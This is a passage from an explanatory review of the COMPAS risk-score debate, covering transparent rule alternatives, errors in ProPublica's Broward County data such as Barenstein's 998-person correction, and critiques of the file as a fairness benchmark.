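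Working from the lower edge avoids this problem, provided the unseen items add nothing to the scores of the people on that edge. The approaches therefore have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the steep effect of youth is more convincing than any one of them alone.

### A rule that uses only age

Rudin and colleagues next applied ProPublica's fairness test to a fully transparent rule that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The rule doesn't use race, but a larger share of the Black defendants were young, so it flagged more of them, including more who had no new arrest.

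The paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls a rule based on age alone as "unfair" as COMPAS. In ProPublica's counts, the gaps for COMPAS were 21 and 20 points, about twice those of the age rule, and the body of the paper says that COMPAS appears more unfair. Adding criminal history can account for the rest of the gaps, since Dressel and Farid's model with age and prior convictions had gaps about as wide as those of COMPAS.

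Rudin and colleagues used the age rule to argue that ProPublica had been inconsistent. ProPublica had controlled for age and criminal history in its regression, which suggests that it considered them legitimate reasons for a higher score, but it did not adjust its error rates for either. This is a fair criticism of using the error rates as evidence of a hidden racial factor. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the errors fall more heavily on Black defendants, whatever their cause. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that any policy aimed at young people will disproportionately affect African Americans in these data.

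### Long records with low scores

Some people in the data had long or serious criminal records but very low violence scores. One person with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, received a 1, the lowest score. Another, with nine arrests and a charge of attempted murder, also received a 1 and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. Rudin and colleagues argued that such scores should be impossible unless someone had entered the data wrongly or left it out, because nothing in the documented formula could cancel out a long record.

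Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction suggests another explanation. On the violent-score curve, a 50-year-old starts about 1.9 points below a 20-year-old, and they found that a history of violence added little. An older person with a long record could therefore rank low even if the data were correct. The formula might be at fault in that case, but the score would not be miscalculated. They could not tell whether such low scores came from data errors or from the formula itself.

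Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and noticed the error on his form only afterwards. He could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues warned that even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's questionnaire. This is too pessimistic, but errors would still affect many people. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 40% of people would have two or more among the 137 items, and about 23% would have at least one among the 26 that feed a given score.

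In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues suggested that bad data might also explain the pairs of Black and white defendants that ProPublica had pictured side by side. ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offences for one white man with a score of 1, but Rudin and colleagues found only two such cases in the county clerk's records, both from the same day. One discrepancy does not discredit all the pairs, but such comparisons prove little when the underlying records are unreliable.

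### Three rules in place of a secret formula

If the secrecy bought greater accuracy, a court might think it worth the cost. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already tested that possibility. Their program, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules, and on the ProPublica data it produced this one:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
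2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The list thus predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will be arrested again, but that a 30-year-old with the same record will not. Angelino and colleagues reported that lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS, which was right about 65% of the defendants in the two-year file. The lists also matched random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to follow.

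CORELS finds a list and proves that no other list in the set it searched does better on the training data, with a penalty for extra rules. While building a list, it calculates the lowest error that any extension of the list could reach, and it drops the list if it has already found a better one. The proof is complete when no candidates are left. It covers only the training data and that type of model, and it does not guarantee accuracy on new defendants, so Angelino and colleagues also tested their lists on data held out from training.

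They cautioned that such lists are for prediction only and do not weigh the harm of jailing someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone who reoffends. The rules may also be less accurate in other places. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023) later suggested that such models might be more accurate when researchers train them separately for each place and keep them up to date. Rudin and colleagues offered the Broward list as evidence that COMPAS had no advantage in accuracy to justify its secrecy. They did not recommend using the list in court.

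### The argument for transparency first

Rudin and colleagues argued from these findings that courts should insist on transparency before debating other kinds of fairness. People can examine a public formula and argue about whether its treatment of age is acceptable, but with a secret one they must first guess what it does, as ProPublica had to. Transparency is also itself a form of fair procedure, because it lets defendants check their own scores.

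It would help judges as well. The COMPAS recidivism scores leave out the current charge, so a defendant with no earlier record who was accused of kidnapping received a 1. A judge who doesn't know this might assume the score already reflects the accusation. Even a judge who knows can't tell how much to adjust the score for the charge.

According to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software*, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison in part because COMPAS had rated him high-risk. He argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to due process. The state supreme court ruled against him in 2016, stressing that the score was only advisory. Brandon Garrett, a Duke law professor who wrote one of the commentaries, found this ironic because the judge who was supposed to decide how much weight to give the score understood the calculation no better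 than the defence did.

Jackson and Mendoza answered that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. They described the model as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed variables, and accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing complexity with secrecy. The distinction is sound, since a simple formula can still be secret. But as Rudin and colleagues replied, the agency's access does not help the defendant, who in Wisconsin receives only a notice that the method is proprietary. They also questioned why courts needed a company to build COMPAS if it was so simple. They welcomed Northpointe's effort to make the model public under a patent, which they called a big change.

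### Chouldechova's objection

Alexandra Chouldechova, whose equation had explained the conflict over error rates, agreed that transparency mattered but thought a simple public formula was not enough. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), she wrote that "algorithms do not do very much". Judges make the decisions, and risk is only one of the things they consider. Nobody has written down how a judge combines risk with everything else, so a fully disclosed risk formula would still leave most of the decision unexplained.

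She also argued that bias caused by unrepresentative data may be no easier to spot in a simple model than in a secret one. She cited studies of a health-care algorithm and of commercial face-analysis software, in which researchers had exposed unequal results with simple statistics. ProPublica likewise calculated COMPAS's error rates without knowing the formula. But it could not establish why the rates differed without the formula, and Rudin and colleagues' argument is strongest on this point.

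Chouldechova also raised the possibility that simplifying a model could make it less fair. Rudin and colleagues replied that there are often many models of nearly equal accuracy, so a search may turn up one that is both simple and fair. They mostly agreed with her on the larger point, and proposed that researchers set out the costs of each decision, including jail, future crime and violations of fairness, and weigh them together. They conceded that even listing those costs would be a major challenge.

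## Errors and limits of the ProPublica data as a benchmark

Most of the studies described so far used ProPublica's two-year file unchanged. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein checked how ProPublica had built it and found 998 people who should have been excluded, all of whom had new arrests. Removing them lowers the share of defendants with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. Other critics doubt that even a corrected file is a suitable benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing methods.

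### The 998 extra people

ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so only people the county had scored by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people without a new arrest, but kept everyone arrested again within two years, regardless of when the county had scored them. For example, it kept someone scored in October 2014 if police arrested them again by the spring of 2016, and excluded them otherwise.

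Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the people in the file by the date of their score. Among people scored in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% had a new arrest. The share jumped to 99% for those scored in the next quarter and was 100% after that.

The original file has 3,251 people with a new arrest out of 7,214, or 45.1%. The correction removes 998 people, all of whom had a new arrest, leaving 2,253 out of 6,216, or 36.2%. Barenstein also tried a cut-off in January 2014, to allow for time that people spent in jail or prison, and got 36.3%. Rudin's team had rebuilt its data from ProPublica's original database, so it may have avoided the mistake, but it did not report the mistake.

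### What the correction changes

The false positive rate stays at 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32.3%, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them.

Removing the 998 people barely changes the false negative rate, because 62% of them had a higher-risk score, compared with 63% of the other people with a new arrest. Accuracy also barely changes, because COMPAS was right about 62% of the people removed, close to its 65% for the whole file.

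Positive predictive value falls because the correction takes away 623 correct higher-risk forecasts and no wrong ones. It drops from 2,035 out of 3,317 to 1,412 out of 2,694. Barenstein's counts give these figures before and after the correction:

| Measure | All | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 7,214 → 6,216 | 3,696 → 3,139 | 2,454 → 2,132 |
| Base rate | 45.1% → 36.2% | 51.4% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 30.2% |
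| False positive rate | 32.3% → 32.3% | 44.8% → 44.8% | 23.5% → 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% → 37.3% | 28.0% → 27.9% | 47.7% → 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% → 52.4% | 63.0% → 54.6% | 59.1% → 48.6% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% → 65.8% | 63.8% → 62.4% | 67.0% → 68.9% |
| Accuracy of predicting no new arrest for anyone | 54.9% → 63.8% | 48.6% → 57.2% | 60.6% → 69.8% |

ProPublica's main finding holds, since the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants hardly change. Northpointe's defence that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups becomes slightly weaker, because the difference in predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6. By that measure, the scores overstated the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants.

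Barenstein did not calculate the last row, but it follows from his counts. In the original file, COMPAS does more than 10 points better than predicting no new arrest for everyone. In the corrected file, it does 2 points better overall and slightly worse for white defendants.

The scores still carry information. Barenstein found that COMPAS ranked defendants equally well in both versions of the file, whereas the blanket forecast cannot rank anyone. Part of the problem is the cut-off of 5. In the original file, people with a new arrest begin to outnumber the rest at a score slightly above 5, but in the corrected file this happens at almost 7. Treating scores of 5 and 6 as low risk would therefore make more forecasts correct.

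Barenstein listed other flaws that he did not try to repair. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 rather than at the time of the score, so the listed ages are too high. This error matters most for models that use narrow age bands. It is also unclear whether the records would show a new arrest of someone who had left Florida.

### What the records measure

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed the data behind pretrial risk tools, with the ProPublica file as their main example. They argued that the file is a poor choice for testing general methods of making algorithms fair, for reasons that removing faulty records would not fix.

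Bao and colleagues' first concern is that the file records arrests, while researchers usually want to know about offences. Comparisons between groups might still be informative if the gap between arrests and offences were the same for everyone, but police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Bao and colleagues also cite research showing that even arrest rates for violent crime, which some had considered an unbiased measure, vary with the offender's race.

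Measuring reoffending by arrests can hide unequal error rates between groups. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 40 of them in the first group but only 20 in the second. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would make no errors on the recorded data, so it would pass any test of equal error rates. Yet it would miss 10 of the 50 people who reoffended in the first group and 30 of the 50 in the second. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) describe such a tool as fair only in an "abstract observed space".

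Criminal history, the main input to most of these models, has the same weakness. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests suggested serious trouble on a white man's record but meant little on a Black man's, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". A model that treats the two records alike would misjudge at least one of the men.

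Recorded race is also unreliable. In one study that Bao and colleagues cite, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as Black. The ProPublica file also treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity, and has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.

Researchers can see whether someone stays out of trouble only if that person is free. If judges detain one racial group more readily, the people whose outcomes are visible differ between groups. ProPublica partly dealt with this by counting people as having no new arrest only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison. But this rule excludes people with no new arrest who spent long periods locked up. Fabris and colleagues add that the file doesn't clearly indicate whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, so researchers have to work it out.

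The outcome also poorly matches the judge's decision. A release hearing concerns the period before trial, and Bao and colleagues note that courts accept few reasons for detention beyond preventing flight and violent crime. But the two-year file counts any new arrest, including those for minor offences or after the original case had closed. Bao and colleagues also call the choice of score cut-off arbitrary. Psychologists who evaluate risk tools normally examine the whole range of scores, whereas many papers on fairness copy ProPublica's division of scores into two groups.

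These are good reasons to expect bias, but they do not show how large it is in Broward County. Nobody has a record of all the offences that defendants there committed. Bao and colleagues accept that this makes the error hard to estimate. Any attempt to correct for the error also depends on guesswork.

### From a fair prediction to a fair decision

Even perfect data would not show whether fairer predictions lead to fairer treatment. Judges can usually ignore a risk score, and Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting they may do so more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It is not yet clear whether this makes detention more or less unequal.

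A researcher who equalises error rates on the ProPublica data also learns nothing about the local rules for setting risk labels and acting on them. Kentucky automatically releases some defendants whom its tool classes as low risk, while most places leave the decision to the judge. In one study, the predicted chance of a new arrest for people labelled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Under its guidelines, the Public Safety Assessment should never be used to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, used it to do so for people with the highest scores.

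Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that people judge a court by its procedure as well as its results. A bail system could be fair even if it treated groups differently, for example by releasing more poor defendants without cash bail. Tests that use only a model's predictions and the recorded outcomes cannot show whether the procedure was fair.

Bao and colleagues found that some papers ignore the criminal justice setting of the data. Some treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant only because the file codes it as "positive". Others count being granted bail as a benefit, although many defendants cannot afford to pay it.

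They advise researchers against using criminal justice data as a generic example for a new fairness method, or drawing broad conclusions about the courts from it. They say researchers who need data to test a method should use well-designed simulations, and those who want to improve the courts should work with people who study them. They also ask computer scientists to document such datasets and to test whether a method still works when its assumptions fail.

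### How often researchers use the file

Fabris and colleagues searched major machine learning conferences and specialised workshops from 2014 to June 2021 and found 558 articles on fairness. The COMPAS data appeared in 81 of them, about one in seven. Only Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict income, appeared in more, with 118. German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, was third with 35. More than 100 of the 226 datasets they identified appeared only once.

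Later surveys of narrower fields show that researchers kept using COMPAS. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training a model without pooling everyone's data, COMPAS appears in 12 of 48 papers. The survey gives the dataset's size as 7,214, the number before Barenstein's correction. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 30 uses of COMPAS, though Adult and German Credit were the most popular datasets.

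Bao and colleagues blame the way computer scientists publish for the continued use of the ProPublica data. Reviewers expect a new method to beat earlier ones on familiar data, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. The file is convenient because it is free, has demographic labels and is known from a famous news story. Each paper that uses it also gives later researchers another reason to use it.

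Results from studies that use the same file may not be comparable. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers on fairness. They could not make an educated guess about which protected characteristics, such as race or sex, the researchers had used in 47 of the experiments. They also found that researchers often delete small minority groups or merge them into one category, and they used COMPAS as their case study. Keeping only Black and white defendants in the two-year file removes 1,064 people, or 15%.

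### The case for keeping it

Some researchers use the data despite knowing the objections. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but reports COMPAS results so that readers can compare its method with the one it improves on, which Kleinberg and colleagues had already tested on COMPAS. It also warns that the file contains no reliable record of who reoffended.

This is a reasonable defence of a technical comparison, but a weaker reason to keep using the uncorrected file. Researchers who remove the 998 people can no longer compare some of their results directly with those in older papers, so they may keep a known mistake in the data to preserve comparability.

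The file has other advantages. Fabris and colleagues note that it comes from a real process, includes protected characteristics and has different base rates for different groups. Using an established file also reassures readers that nobody invented the data to suit the method. The file contains scores from a tool that a county was using, which a simulation cannot provide. Researchers studying COMPAS itself have a much better reason to use it than those who need a convenient dataset. Public access also made Barenstein's correction possible.

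### Models that disagree with each other

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found a different problem with the data, which concerns new models rather than the COMPAS scores. They trained 101 random forests on it, each on a different random resample of the same training records, and compared the predictions for people they had held back. For each person, they measured "self-consistency", the chance that two of these models agree:

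self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that predict no new arrest, and B₁ is the number that predict a new arrest. If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the prediction depends on which resample the model was trained on.

About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Predictions were almost equally arbitrary for both racial groups. But a court that adopted any one of these models would decide some cases almost by chance, even if the model's overall accuracy and error rates looked acceptable.

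Cooper and colleagues then combined many models by majority vote and made no prediction when the models disagreed too much. With logistic regression, the false positive rates of white and non-white defendants differed by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The average gap for single models was also small, at 2.1 points, but the gap varied from model to model. They concluded that predictions on most fairness benchmarks are close to fair even without methods meant to improve fairness, and that papers comparing only a few models can give misleading results.

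Cooper and colleagues' evidence of instability is stronger than their evidence that unfairness disappears. Their average false positive rates for single models were 12.6% and 14.7%, far below the 25.3% and 42.9% that Dressel and Farid got for white and Black defendants with the same kind of model. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. Cooper and colleagues also grouped all non-white defendants together, and their system removes many of the hardest cases by declining to predict them. With random forests, it would have declined in almost half of the cases. None of this affects the 21-point gap in COMPAS's own false positive rates, which is calculated directly from its scores without training a new model.

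### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the ProPublica data in very different ways. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) tests a new method on COMPAS, while noting that critics have faulted the data for measurement errors and for its distance from real court outcomes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses COMPAS as the real-world case for a method that estimates how far race causes differences in scores. The doubts about recorded race and criminal history apply to any such estimate.

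*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses the scores themselves to show how the evaluation of a tool depends on the weight given to accuracy and to fairness. This requires converting the ten-point score into a probability. Since the score is a rank, the conversion adds an assumption, and accuracy measures based on those probabilities are sensitive to the inflated base rate.

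*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses COMPAS as a case study to argue that making predictions fairer does not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters". That may be true of the models tested, but Bao and colleagues advised against basing general claims about criminal justice on one county's arrest records.

The experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) comes closer to the simulations they recommended. The researchers could not obtain the samples that two earlier studies had drawn from COMPAS, so they could not tell whether those samples reflected the biases of the original data. They drew their own and altered protected characteristics to create a synthetic version with equal base rates. This let them control the difference in base rates, which had caused much of the 2016 dispute. However, their participants judged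 parole cases, while the people in ProPublica's data were awaiting trial.

### Other data

Researchers who want to study the courts can use other datasets. *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* (Zilka, Butcher and Weller, 2022) identified 30 and documented 15 of them in detail. The closest substitute for the ProPublica file is the Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project, which followed 22,986 adults charged in October 2017 until their cases ended or until the end of 2018. Its data has about 700 variables, including full criminal histories, release decisions, later arrests and the components of a risk score with public rules, so researchers don't have to guess the formula. However, it does not identify Hispanic defendants.

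Other datasets are larger but suited to different questions. NeuLaw has more than 22 million court records from New York City, Miami-Dade County and Harris County, Texas, but does not report reoffending. JUSTFAIR covers more than 570,000 federal sentences and names the judges, which makes it useful for studying their decisions, but it lacks criminal histories.

Most of these sources still depend on police and court records. The Pathways to Desistance study is a rare exception, having followed 1,354 young people for seven years and collected both self-reported offences and official arrests. Researchers can use it to examine how often an offence leads to an arrest, but all the participants had committed serious offences as juveniles and do not represent defendants in general. Zilka and colleagues found no way to link individual records across the datasets, so this information cannot fill the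 gap in the Broward County data.

Researchers testing methods that aren't specific to the courts can use the 44 annotated datasets in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which come from fields such as finance, education and law. The paper gives default choices for preparing each dataset, which makes it easier to repeat an experiment exactly. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.
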